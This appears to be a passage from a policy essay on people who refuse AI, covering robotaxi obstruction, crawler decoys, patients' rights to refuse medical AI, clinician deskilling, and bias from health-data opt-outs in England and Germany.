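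Using facial recognition to identify jaywalkers who delay robotaxis would turn every car into a moving police camera. Each would film people going to a clinic or a protest, most of whom have never used the service or agreed to be filmed. Facial recognition also makes mistakes, and the people it misidentifies would have to prove they were somewhere else. These harms far outweigh a few seconds' delay. A company should keep footage of collisions and serious threats, delete the rest quickly, and leave jaywalkers unidentified.

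**Social pressure** is the remedy Changing Lanes prefers. It compares cutting off a robotaxi with smoking in a restaurant, which became shameful as well as illegal, and suggests using a loud alarm or a remote operator's voice to embarrass the offender. A voice may help with someone who refuses to move. An alarm would wake the neighbours, and it would also go off at a confused man who has stopped in the road.

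**Accepting the delay** is often the best answer. If a pedestrian saves 20 seconds by crossing and the car's only passenger loses 8, the crossing saves time overall. But 40 passengers on a bus delayed by the same 8 seconds would together lose more than five minutes. A city could therefore tolerate casual crossing on most streets and protect its main bus routes with better signals.

Changing Lanes objects that small delays could add up until traffic stops, trapping ambulances. This could happen on a busy street, where thirty stops of 8 seconds would add four minutes to a ride. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes Millard-Ball's scenario in which people go back to driving themselves because pedestrians still give way to human drivers. That would also be bad for pedestrians if human drivers were more dangerous than autonomous vehicles. But the evidence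 so far shows a small effect, so a city can start by accepting the delay and measuring it, and put up barriers only where it becomes serious.

### Attacks on robotaxis

In June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, people vandalised several Waymo cars and set them on fire. Waymo withdrew its cars from downtown. The police warned that burning lithium-ion batteries release toxic gases, which endanger bystanders and firefighters as well as anyone in the car. Later that week, Waymo cut back service in several cities before another day of protests.

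Withdrawing cars early is probably the best protection, because it prevents passengers from being trapped and cars from being burned beside a crowd. But it also strands people who need a ride home, possibly to get away from the same crowd. A company should therefore finish the trips already under way, drop passengers outside the danger area and promptly tell others that no car is coming.

People can endanger passengers without vandalizing the car. In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo and asked the woman inside for her phone number. A car should not hit people who block it, but stopping for the men also kept her there. Şahin and colleagues cite news reports of interference ranging from rude gestures to pointing a gun.

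If people surround a car, it should leave by any clear route, reversing if necessary, and otherwise stay where it is. The doors should stay locked from the outside, but passengers should always be able to open them from the inside, because staying in the car may be safer while people are shouting but not once something is burning. The passenger also needs to be able to talk immediately to a person who can see the car's surroundings and call the police. The case for keeping video is much stronger here than for jaywalking, since somebody may have committed a serious crime.

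A human driver who feared for her life might force her way through a crowd. A driverless car should not, because its software can't reliably distinguish a man with a brick from a teenager whom the crowd has pushed against the bonnet. In rare cases this will leave a passenger worse off than she would be with a human driver, and the company should prepare for those cases by arranging fast help rather than by making the car more aggressive.

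A resident who puts a traffic cone on a driverless car's bonnet to stop it falls somewhere between exploiting the system and attacking it. She damages nothing and threatens nobody. Treating her like an arsonist would be unjust, and might persuade her neighbours that she is right. An employee can remove the cone, and city officials can hear her complaint.

### When a refusal is ignored

Website owners have had a similar dispute with AI companies over crawlers, the programs that collect pages for training AI models. An owner can post a notice that crawlers should stay away, but compliance is largely voluntary, and some crawlers have ignored these notices. Some owners now respond with decoy pages that waste the crawlers' time. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began offering decoy pages to its customers in March 2025. Some artists also release images that corrupt AI training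 data.

Many of these people would have been satisfied if the crawler had stayed off their sites. By ignoring an easy, peaceful way to refuse, the companies gave them a reason to try sabotage. Bad data can also harm users of the model who had no part in the dispute. Honouring the refusal is safer, even for a company that cares only about its own product.

A web crawler can skip a page whose owner objects, but a robotaxi company can't avoid objectors as completely, because they still have to share the road with its cars. The company can keep empty cars from circling or waiting outside an objector's house, and the city can hear objections before it allows the service to expand.

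## Caring safely for patients who refuse AI

A hospital can respect a refusal more fully than a robotaxi company can, because a doctor can turn off a note-taking program for a single appointment. But some medical software works in the background, such as a program that sets the order in which a radiologist sees scans. Patients who refuse AI also need a way to get care without it, which depends on doctors still having the time and skill to work unaided.

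### Handling a refusal

When a patient with a complex condition asks her physician not to use a large language model in her care, Temsah and colleagues advise him to begin by asking what she thinks its use involves and what worries her. If she doesn't want an outside company to receive her records, she might accept a model that runs on the hospital's own computers. If she wants a human to decide on her treatment, the physician can describe how he checks the model's suggestions. If she doubts that the model works for people like her, he should tell her how it performed in tests on similar patients, or admit that nobody has tested it on them. He should also ask whether she wants her records kept out of AI training, which is a separate choice.

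A survey respondent quoted in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* (Smith and Ives, 2025) pointed out that many patients never object because they don't know that their doctors use AI. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* (2025) proposes an explanation that takes 60 to 90 seconds. The clinician says in one sentence that AI will assist and that a human remains responsible, spends half a minute on the software's purpose and limitations, and offers a link to more detail. The patient then explains in their own words what the AI adds and where it falls short.

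Next, the physician has to find out which uses of AI the hospital can turn off. The answers might look like this:

| Use of AI | Can the hospital turn it off for one patient? | Alternative | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing up the appointment | Yes | The doctor types the notes | A few minutes |
| Suggesting diagnoses | Yes | The doctor reviews the records alone or with a colleague | Slower review |
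| Checking mammograms | Yes, if a second radiologist is free | Two radiologists read the images | Some cancers found later |
| Ordering the queue of scans | Perhaps not | Staff judge the urgency of her scan themselves | Possible delay |

Temsah and colleagues distinguish between a patient's request that a hospital not use AI in her care and a request that it run a separate service without AI. They give considerable weight to the first, particularly when it protects her privacy or when software would make an important decision. A separate service takes staff time and money that other patients also need, so they find a demand for one harder to justify.

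A patient who refuses AI often needs the hospital both to turn it off and to have a person do the work instead. If the hospital turns off its AI but has nobody to read her mammogram, she has to go without one. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, argues that a right to refuse is meaningful only if patients have a clinically reasonable alternative. The hospital could provide one without a second radiology department by paying a radiologist elsewhere to read her images.

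The physician should then explain what the alternative involves, including anything it does worse. Temsah and colleagues think refusal should not lead to coercion or reduced care. Results may still differ, because a doctor who reads a thick file without AI may take longer or miss something. But the hospital shouldn't penalize the patient for refusing, for example by moving her to the back of the waiting list.

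Finally, the physician records the patient's reasons for refusing AI, the uses they agreed to avoid and any limits on the agreement. Otherwise the next doctor may turn the note-taking program back on. The record should also cover emergencies. If the patient arrives unconscious with a suspected stroke, nobody has time to look for a doctor who will read the scan unaided, and she can't say whether her objection applies. Yu accepts that emergencies may call for exceptions, but does not think safety automatically overrides a patient's wishes. If she has a chronic condition, there is usually time to ask her beforehand. Children are a harder case, since a teenager may accept AI that her parents reject.

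### Whether patients have a right to refuse

Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, describe a right to have physicians alone make the diagnosis and plan the treatment. The right doesn't cover all equipment that contains AI, so a patient could presumably refuse an AI diagnosis but not insist on an older scanner.

One argument for this right is that doctors help patients work out what they want. A violinist with a tumour in her hand may care more about keeping her fingers nimble than about the best odds of survival, and she may realise this only while talking to her doctor. Software that ranks treatments by survival could displace that conversation. Another argument is that AI can be biased in ways neither she nor her doctor can detect. She may also reasonably worry about what AI will do to medicine or society, and not want to take part.

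The argument from bias may weaken with time. Human doctors are biased too and can't always explain their hunches, so if tests show that a program does better than doctors for people like the violinist, she has a reason to accept it. Such tests wouldn't weaken the argument about values. But that argument supports keeping the doctor more than it supports excluding the software, because a doctor who uses AI can still talk to her about her hand.

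Patients' worries about society raise a different problem. Ploug and Holm see the right to a physician's diagnosis mainly as a political protection, and they limit it to concerns that meet standards of rationality and public reason (roughly, reasons that people with other beliefs could accept). To apply those standards, a hospital would have to judge each patient's politics or religion. It is simpler and fairer to base the right on the patient's autonomy and on respect for different ways of life, so that patients don't have to defend their political views to get care.

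Bioethicists who accept an autonomy-based right to refuse AI have proposed that it should not oblige a doctor to give futile treatment or cause unnecessary harm, oblige a hospital to bear excessive costs, or deprive other patients of adequate care. Because doctors normally have to accept a refusal even when it will hurt the patient, the limit on harm makes most sense as a limit on what the doctor must do. A surgeon may decline to operate without a guidance system that he considers essential, but he may not operate on a patient against her will.

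The other limits will probably matter more often. A patient who refuses AI can't infect anybody, unlike someone who refuses a vaccine, but a radiologist who spends an extra hour on her scans has an hour less for other patients' scans.

Some patients don't think they should have a say in their doctors' tools. "You don't ask the patient whether the doctor is allowed to use computers," said one participant in *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence*, a study of stroke care, although only a few others shared that view. The comparison works well for a program that looks up drug doses, but less well for one that shapes the diagnosis. Temsah and colleagues compare that kind of program to a trainee taking part in an operation, and patients have a recognised interest in knowing about a trainee's involvement.

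Ploug and Holm themselves think refusal protects patients poorly. It doesn't correct a biased program, the patient loses any benefit of AI, and she will be more tempted to stop refusing as those benefits grow. They prefer a right to a second opinion, which could come from another, independent AI system. This would help a patient who fears a mistake, but not one who objects to sending her records to a software company, since a second program would mean sending them to another. In 2025 they and three co-authors called for a longer list of rights, including rights to an explanation and to withdraw consent, according to the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination*.

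### The law and AI note-taking

Patients in the European Union have no specific right to refuse medical AI, according to *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (van Kolfschooten, 2024). The right to physical integrity lets a patient turn down a robot operation or a partly automated diagnosis, but it doesn't oblige the hospital to provide a human instead. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some AI decisions, but excludes those made with medical devices.

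Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it significantly affects them. Most medical AI advises a doctor, so the word "solely" appears to exclude much of it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A patient might make the same argument about an AI diagnosis that doctors almost always accept, but the case was not about medicine.

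In the UK, a patient may refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* points out that it is less clear whether she can stop a laboratory from using AI to examine a tissue sample she has already given. Courts have traditionally left the choice of tests to doctors.

Guidance on AI note-taking is more specific. The software listens to an appointment and drafts notes for the doctor to check. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 official documents in English, 13 of which dealt directly with AI note-taking or AI-written records. The rules vary:

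- NHS England asks hospitals and practices to be transparent about how they use and share the information.
- Australia's health-care safety commission allows them to tell patients through posters, registration forms or booking information.
- New Zealand's medical council requires informed consent before a doctor uses AI to record a consultation.
- Saskatchewan's privacy commissioner expects written consent, and asks whether staff are available to take notes if a patient refuses.
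- Ontario's privacy commissioner expects patients who refuse to receive the same or a similar level of care.

Announcing AI note-taking on a poster makes it opt-out, meaning patients are included unless they say no. A poster is cheap, but a patient who reads little English may never know she had a choice.

Many patients want to be asked for consent, rather than just informed by a poster. In *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026) surveyed patients at an English fracture clinic. Of the 54 who answered, 24 wanted the clinic to ask for consent every time it used the software, and 12 preferred that it not use the software at all. However, in answer to another question, 13 said they would rather not be told about it. The sample is too small to predict how many patients would refuse elsewhere, and ticking a box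 in a waiting room is easier than saying no to a doctor.

Atiku found that few of the documents specify who writes the notes after a refusal. If 4 of the 18 patients in a morning clinic refuse, the same proportion as in the survey, and typing adds four minutes to each of their appointments, the doctor finishes 16 minutes late. The delay is small, but a doctor who has to absorb it alone has a reason to talk patients out of refusing, so the clinic should leave a gap in the schedule.

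### What a patient gives up

Refusing AI in breast screening has a measurable downside. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group screened without AI. In the other group, the software assigned each mammogram to one radiologist or two and helped them detect cancers.

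Screening found 80.5% of breast cancers with AI and 73.8% without. If 1,000 women with breast cancer all refused AI, screening would therefore find 67 fewer cancers, though the margin of error runs from fewer than 10 to nearly 130. Refusing AI would not reduce false alarms, because screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer with or without AI.

The trial's main purpose was to count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to treat an increase of less than 20% as acceptable, so they could conclude that AI was not meaningfully worse. They did not show that a woman who refuses AI is more likely to have an interval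 cancer.

The figure of 67 also leaves out cancers that nobody had found by the next screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that screening in the same trial detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Adding the interval cancers brings the totals to about 8.0 and 6.8. Because the researchers assigned women at random, both groups should have had roughly the same number of cancers.

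Some of the gap may consist of cancers still hidden in women screened without AI, in which case the figure of 67 understates the harm of refusing. The gap may also include overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble, and women screened without AI would then have avoided treatment they didn't need. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so nobody can yet say how much of the gap each explains.

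A doctor could tell a patient that AI finds cancer in one or two more women out of every 1,000 screened, but that nobody knows whether it saves lives. The doctor could add that if the patient refuses AI, two radiologists will read her mammogram, as European guidelines recommend.

The harm from refusing a chatbot's help with a diagnosis is less certain. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, scored 76%, and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. On that evidence, a patient would lose little by refusing. But GPT-4 scored 92% by itself, so the physicians gained little from a model that did better than they did. Refusing could do more harm now that models are stronger, especially if doctors learn to use them well.

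A patient who refuses AI also avoids the errors it introduces. In an experiment that Sánchez reports, researchers gave radiologists suggestions, some of them wrong, and said they came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestions were right, but only 46% when they were wrong. The suggestions were wrong far more often than real software's would be, so the experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead doctors but not how often it does in practice.

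### How the alternative can get worse

In the Swedish trial, radiologists working without AI found 73.8% of cancers, but they routinely read mammograms in pairs. Doctors who have relied on AI for ten years and work without it only when a patient refuses may do worse.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues found signs of such a decline in colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and then used it in only some examinations. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

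*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reports that the 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Working without AI, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the software arrived, but in only 22.4% of 648 afterwards. At that rate, in 60 of every 1,000 patients, they would miss growths they would previously have found.

If AI caused the fall, patients who refuse it are worse off than if the hospital had never bought it. Their doctor is now out of practice, which they did not choose when they refused the software.

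The study has serious weaknesses. The number of colonoscopies at the centres rose from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the doctors may have been tired or rushed as a result. Zhou points out that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can greatly affect what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

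The patients also differed between the two periods. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised the detection rate rather than lowered it, because men have more adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex, but other differences between the patients could have contributed to it.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with nearly three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Either could lead to missed adenomas, but the remedies may differ. A doctor who has started waiting for the software to mark something might only need a reminder to search properly, while a lost skill takes practice to recover. In an eye-tracking study, doctors using AI moved their eyes around the screen less, which offers some support for a change in habits.

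Apart from the study by Budzyń and colleagues, Sánchez found no direct evidence that doctors get worse at working without AI, and Budzyń and colleagues say their study only offers hypotheses for proper trials to test. The study is a reason to take precautions, but a weak reason to remove the software. Zhou reports that a review of 44 randomised trials found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of that advantage might not be real, if the doctors working without AI in those trials already depended on it. Zhou thinks this is hard to establish without examining how each trial was run.

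### Keeping the fallback path safe

Doctors can preserve their skills by sometimes working with the AI turned off. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues recommend scheduling this practice, either in simulations or during routine work. They don't regard every lost skill as harmful, since a doctor who spends less effort spotting growths may spend more on examining hidden parts of the bowel. The danger is that a hospital won't preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

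When doctors practise without AI during routine work, some patients who want AI go without it. If the software raises detection by eight percentage points, turning it off for 100 of these patients would cause doctors to miss growths in about eight more of them. The hospital should at least ask them first. Simulations and recorded examinations avoid this problem, although doctors may concentrate harder when they know they are practising.

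Radiologists have a better option, because a mammogram doesn't change while they look at it. They can record an opinion first, then look at the software's marks and revise the opinion if necessary. This gives them practice reading without AI on every case, and the patient still gets the benefit of AI. The hospital would lose some of the time that the software saves.

The hospital also needs enough staff to read scans without AI. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) notes that a shortage of breast radiologists already makes double reading hard to sustain in several countries. AI eases that shortage by reducing the reading work, which fell by 44% in the Swedish trial. But a hospital that cuts its staff by the same amount may have too few radiologists to provide a second reading for women who refuse AI.

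A hospital needs few extra radiologists if few women refuse AI. Screening 100,000 women takes 200,000 readings if two radiologists read each scan. If AI cuts the number of readings by 44%, it takes about 112,000. If 5% of the women refuse, the total rises to about 116,000, only 4% more than if everyone accepted. If 20% refuse, it is 16% more. Refusals will therefore rarely justify a hospital's claim that it lacks the staff to offer an alternative, unless it has very few radiologists to begin with.

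This spare capacity also protects patients who accept AI. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, warns that AI could suddenly become unavailable in a cyber-attack. A hospital that can't read a scan without software would then be unable to treat patients, whether they had accepted AI or refused it. Refusers alone therefore shouldn't have to pay to keep doctors in practice.

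Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to separately measure doctors' performance with and without AI. A combined figure could hide a decline, because a large improvement among patients who accept AI would outweigh a fall among the few who don't. Temsah and colleagues call for safeguards against second-class care for patients who refuse.

Refusals alone will seldom provide enough data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the one in Poland, a hospital would need about 800 colonoscopies without AI before the change and another 800 after it. If it performs 5,000 a year and 2% of patients refuse AI, only 100 a year are done without it, so collecting the second 800 would take eight years. Practice sessions could supply more results, and hospitals could pool their figures.

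The clinic could also send everyone who refuses AI to the same few doctors. If 20 doctors share 100 such patients a year, each performs five unaided examinations, but if two doctors see them all, each performs 50. Those two would stay practiced at working without AI, and before a patient decides, the clinic could tell her how often they find adenomas unaided.

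## Correcting for people who are missing from the data

A patient can accept AI in her own treatment and still refuse to let anyone use her records to build it. Her refusal protects her privacy, but it also leaves her out of the data used to train the software. If the people who refuse differ from those who don't, the software's estimates will be wrong, and most wrong for the people who refused.

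### How an opt-out reaches a model

England's National Health Service (NHS) has a national data opt-out, which lets patients keep their confidential information out of most research and planning without affecting their own care. The UK Health Security Agency's *Approval standards and guidelines* (2025) describes how the agency applies it. Before releasing data, the agency sends the patients' NHS numbers to a central service, which removes anyone who has opted out and returns the list. The agency then releases only the records of the patients who remain.

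NHS Digital's *Applying the national data opt-out* requires removing the entire record of a patient who has opted out, not just the name. The opt-out is not retrospective, so nobody has to recall data released before the patient objected.

Suppose a hospital uses the remaining records to predict strokes. The risk is 2% among patients who stay in the data and 4% among those who leave. If 5% leave, the true average is

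`0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 4% = 2.1%`

but the data show 2.0%. In a district where 20% leave, the true average is 2.4%. The data still show 2.0%, which is a sixth too low, so a hospital serving 100,000 people there would plan for 2,000 strokes and have to treat 2,400.

The error in the average risk estimate equals the share of people who opt out of sharing their data multiplied by the difference in risk between them and those who stay, so it is small when few opt out. But for a patient who opted out, the model estimates a risk of 2% when her actual risk is 4%, no matter how few others did the same. Her doctor may still use the model on her, because she opted out of sharing her data, not of being treated with AI.

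A good model can avoid part of this error. If the people who left have more strokes only because they are older, a model that takes age into account will still estimate the risk correctly for a 75-year-old who left. Its estimate will be wrong if the people who left also differ in ways the records don't capture, for example if people who distrust the NHS also put off seeing a doctor.

### The English opt-out

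In May 2021 the government announced a plan to collect GP records in a central database and gave patients until 23 June to object. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, found that the share of patients who had opted out rose from 2.77% at the end of May to 4.97% at the end of June. About 1.34 million people opted out that month. The share was 5.40% in January 2024 and 5.62% on 31 May 2026.

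Opt-out rates varied widely around the national rate. At the end of June 2021, 6.37% of people in their thirties had opted out, compared with 1.38% of children under ten. The rate was 5.53% for women and 4.41% for men, and it ranged from 2.31% in Doncaster to 11.35% in Oldham. Tazare and colleagues found no clear relationship between an area's opt-out rate and how deprived it was.

In a letter to MPs in August 2026, a health minister reported about 60,000 new opt-outs in four months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*). He attributed the rise to media interest and said he was worried about mistrust of Palantir, the American data company behind the NHS's Federated Data Platform. The increase is only about 0.1% of the population.

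Many more people think they have opted out than have. In a May 2026 survey of 1,279 UK adults, described in Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* (2026), 27% believed they had opted out. The survey covered the whole UK, not just England. Some respondents may have used a separate opt-out held by their GP, but only about 3% of English patients have one. Probably at least two-thirds of the 27% are mistaken, and researchers may be using their records against their wishes. Another 36% of respondents didn't know they could opt out.

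This confusion also makes it hard to learn from the survey why people leave, because most of those who said they had opted out are still in the data. Understanding Patient Data reports that 64% of them were confident in the NHS's data protection, compared with 52% of all respondents. It concludes that opting out reflects caution and a desire for control more than blanket resistance, which may still be true. Women in the survey reported fewer opt-outs than men, which is the reverse of the official figures.

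### Germany's electronic patient record

Since the start of 2025, Germany's public health insurers have created an electronic record for every member who doesn't object. heise online's *Electronic patient record* (2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,037 members. Nine percent had objected or had their record deleted, but only 12% used theirs on a phone or tablet. Seventy-one percent did not manage their record themselves, and 75% of this group said they had not yet looked into it.

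The official counts show the same gap. gematik's *Ein Jahr ePA für alle* (2026), a fact sheet from Germany's digital-health agency, lists nearly 73 million records in April 2026 but only about 5.1 million of the digital IDs that members need to manage them. By September about 5.85 million members, or 8%, had registered, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Elektronische Patientenakte* (2026). Polls give higher figures. In one reported in Hesse's *Bekannt, aber kaum genutzt* (2026), 23.5% of respondents said they used the record, perhaps because some counted their doctor's use as their own.

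The adoption share is over 90% if adopting means having a record, and about 8% if it means registering to use it. A member who has never opened the app has neither refused the record nor really adopted it. The record still affects her, because up to 93,000 medical and dental practices open their patients' records each week.

Her data will also go to researchers. From January 2027, a national research centre will receive data from patients' records, with codes in place of names, unless the patient objects (AOK Nordost's *Drei von vier Berlinern befürworten Nutzung von ePA-Daten für die Forschung* (2026)). In Berlin, 76% of people approve of this and about one in ten intend to object. But in the 2025 survey only 25% of members knew that researchers might use their data, so a low objection rate will not prove that everyone else agreed.

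Including people who never use the app should make the German data more representative, but a record may contain very little. By April 2026 the system had received just over 100 million documents, or about 1.4 per record, and some patients told the consumer federation that their records were empty. A model that treats an empty record as a sign of good health will underestimate the patient's risk, much as if she had opted out.

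### What missing records do to research

Tazare and colleagues looked at two ways opt-outs can damage studies, one of which is by making them smaller. They imagined a study of 10 million adults that had an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a rare cancer from 1 to 1.22 cases per 100,000 people a year. That chance falls to 78% if 5% of people opt out at random, and to 71% if 20% do. Researchers could make up for this by studying more people or waiting longer.

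Tazare and colleagues simulated 10 million people, of whom 10% had anxiety and 1% had a rare cancer, with no connection between the two. If only one of the conditions affected who opted out, the comparison remained correct, though less precise. If both did, a false link between anxiety and the cancer could appear.

Suppose that 20% of people with anxiety, cancer or both opt out, but only 5% of everyone else does. Anxious people opt out at the same rate whether or not they have cancer, so the cancer rate among those who remain is still 1%. Among people without anxiety, cancer patients opt out more often than healthy people, so the cancer rate in the data falls to 0.84%. Anxious people now appear to have a 19% higher risk of cancer. A health service that relied on this data could frighten them and pay for years of unnecessary tests.

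Lewis and Hardelid (2020), in *National data opt out programme*, worked out how wrong maternity statistics could be in Bradford City, Merton and Oldham, where 0.3%, 2.7% and 10.1% of patients had opted out. They assumed that women giving birth opted out at the same rate as everyone else in the area. They then recalculated the figures assuming that a particular outcome occurred in none of the missing births, at the usual rate, or in all of them.

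In Oldham, 1.22% of recorded babies weighed less than 1,500 grams, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.1% to 11.2%. The upper limit is about nine times the published rate. For caesarean sections, which are much more common, the published figure was 28.3% and the range was 25.5% to 35.6%.

The upper limit for low birth weight is unrealistic as a forecast because it would require every missing baby to have a low birth weight. If the missing babies were twice as likely as the others to have one, Oldham's true rate would be about 1.34%. That is well within the published margin of error, 0.89% to 1.66%, so chance affects the rate for a single year of births in one town more than opt-outs do.

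In a national dataset, opt-outs can cause more error than chance does. With 10 million people, chance would shift the 2% stroke estimate by only about 0.01 percentage points, but a 5% opt-out would shift it by 0.1. The published margin of error would look reassuringly narrow but would not include the true figure.

### Whether the harm is overstated

Privacy campaigners think researchers exaggerate this problem. medConfidential's *Opt out rates over time* (2025) calls the argument "always hypothetical" and points out that opt-out rates are much the same in rich and poor areas. The group says that officials warned opt-outs would ruin England's cancer registry, but that this didn't happen. It adds that if opt-outs had distorted the data collected during the pandemic, researchers would have said so loudly.

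The campaigners are right that neither study measured harm. Tazare and colleagues themselves cite evidence that one large research database was broadly representative in May 2021, when the opt-out rate was still under 3%. At the present rate, the true national average would be at least 10% above the estimate only if people who opted out had at least three times the risk of those who stayed.

Their other evidence is weaker. Similar opt-out rates in rich and poor areas don't show that sick and healthy people opt out equally often. The pandemic dataset left out only people with a GP opt-out, so it had fewer gaps than data from which the NHS removes everyone with a national opt-out. By March 2025 at least 1.4 million people had a national opt-out but no GP opt-out. Researchers would also struggle to find the distortion, because the rules rightly forbid them to identify who is missing. The harm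 to national averages is probably small today, but that doesn't help a hospital in Oldham, where the opt-out rate is twice as high, or a patient whose own risk the model gets wrong.

### Why the usual repairs fail

Medical records always have gaps, and statisticians have good ways of filling them. In multiple imputation, software predicts a missing value several times from the rest of the record and checks how much the results vary. For example, a patient's age, prescriptions and lung disease are strong clues to whether she smokes. If her whole record is missing, the software has nothing to predict from, and Lewis and Hardelid warn that imputation may add to the bias.

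Researchers can also weight the data. If 20% of women in their thirties have left and nobody else has, counting each remaining one as 1.25 women restores the right balance of ages. But this works only if the women who left resemble those who stayed. If the women who left have twice the risk of stroke, counting the healthier women more heavily doesn't reveal it.

Weighting also needs detailed figures on who left. The NHS publishes opt-out rates by age, sex and area, but Tazare and colleagues could not get rates for combinations of these, such as women in their thirties in Oldham, or for particular illnesses. The statistics also omit ethnicity. In a blog post for Understanding Patient Data, Tazare and Strongman compare the problem to a jigsaw puzzle with an unknown section missing.

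### Better ways to handle the gap

The cheapest improvement would be for the NHS to publish opt-out rates by ethnicity, long-term illness and combinations of age, sex and area. It could calculate the rates itself and release only totals, leaving out groups so small that a figure might identify someone. Researchers could then weight their data properly and would know which groups to worry about.

A separate survey could show how the missing people differ from those in the data. Patients who have opted out may still agree to share their health information for a single study, so researchers could invite some of them to take part. About 1,500 volunteers would be enough to estimate a 4% risk to within one percentage point. Researchers would have to check, with each volunteer's permission, that she has opted out, because many people are wrong about their own status. The survey would still miss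 people who refuse surveys.

Until somebody does this work, researchers should publish wider margins of error. They could state that people who left might have anything from half to three times the risk of those who stayed. In the stroke example, the true average would then lie between 1.95% and 2.2% with a 5% opt-out, and between 1.8% and 2.8% with a 20% opt-out. Choosing these limits takes judgement, but it is better than silently assuming that both groups have the same risk. The UK Health Security Agency already requires applicants for its data to consider how opt-outs affect sample size and representativeness.

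Doctors also need a warning, which the software could display when the model had little data from their area or from patients of the same age with the same condition. A doctor who sees it can give more weight to their own examination of the patient. The software can't flag individual patients who have opted out, because NHS Digital forbids organisations to store that on a patient's record.

### Keeping people in the data

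A health service could also reduce bias by working around the opt-out, which does not apply to properly anonymised data. Researchers trained Foresight, a model that predicts patients' future health, on records from about 57 million people in England, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. The NHS left out people who had blocked sharing by their GP, but it did not apply other opt-outs because the data were "de-identified", as DESIblitz reports. medConfidential argues in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that such data are still personal. The project is now paused. Even if the NHS acted legally, patients who discover that their opt-outs were not applied have less reason to trust its future promises.

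Clear information may do better. When Salford, near Manchester, combined its GP and hospital records, it wrote to every patient, and fewer than 0.2% of nearly 250,000 people opted out. Lewis and Hardelid contrast this with care.data, a failed national scheme that relied on leaflets most people reportedly never saw. But Salford's scheme was local and dates from more than a decade before their paper, and some patients may not have read the letter.

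An honest awareness campaign could also lead more people to opt out. medConfidential expects it to raise the opt-out rate towards 20%, roughly the share of people who already believe they have opted out. The whole country would then resemble the district in the stroke example. That would make research harder, but the NHS shouldn't depend on patients' confusion to keep its data complete.

The NHS could lose fewer patients' records by offering a more precise choice. In the 2026 survey, about half of respondents supported the NHS working with universities, but only 35% supported it working with technology companies. Among those who remembered news about Palantir, 41% said it made them more likely to opt out or stay out. Yet the national opt-out does not currently apply to products in the Federated Data Platform, according to a ministerial answer published by the UK Parliament. A patient who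 opts out in protest at Palantir therefore withdraws her records from university research, while the platform can still use them. If she could refuse the platform and allow university research, cancer researchers might keep her data.

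## Supporting old equipment and switching it off

A phone company can't run a whole network for the last few customers who want their old lines, though a health service can leave a patient's records out of its data for as long as she likes. The old phone lines are a legacy system, meaning older equipment or software still in use after its replacement has arrived. The owner of a legacy system can keep supporting it, translate between it and the new system, isolate it so that its faults can't spread, or retire it.

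Suppose a hospital has a twenty-year-old scanner that can't use modern encryption. The hospital could let its whole network accept the old encryption. It could put a small computer beside the scanner to receive the images and send them on securely, or unplug the scanner from the network and carry the images on a disk. It could also replace the scanner. Accepting the old encryption is the least trouble for the scanner's users, but it exposes everyone else on the network.

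### Britain's telephone switch-off

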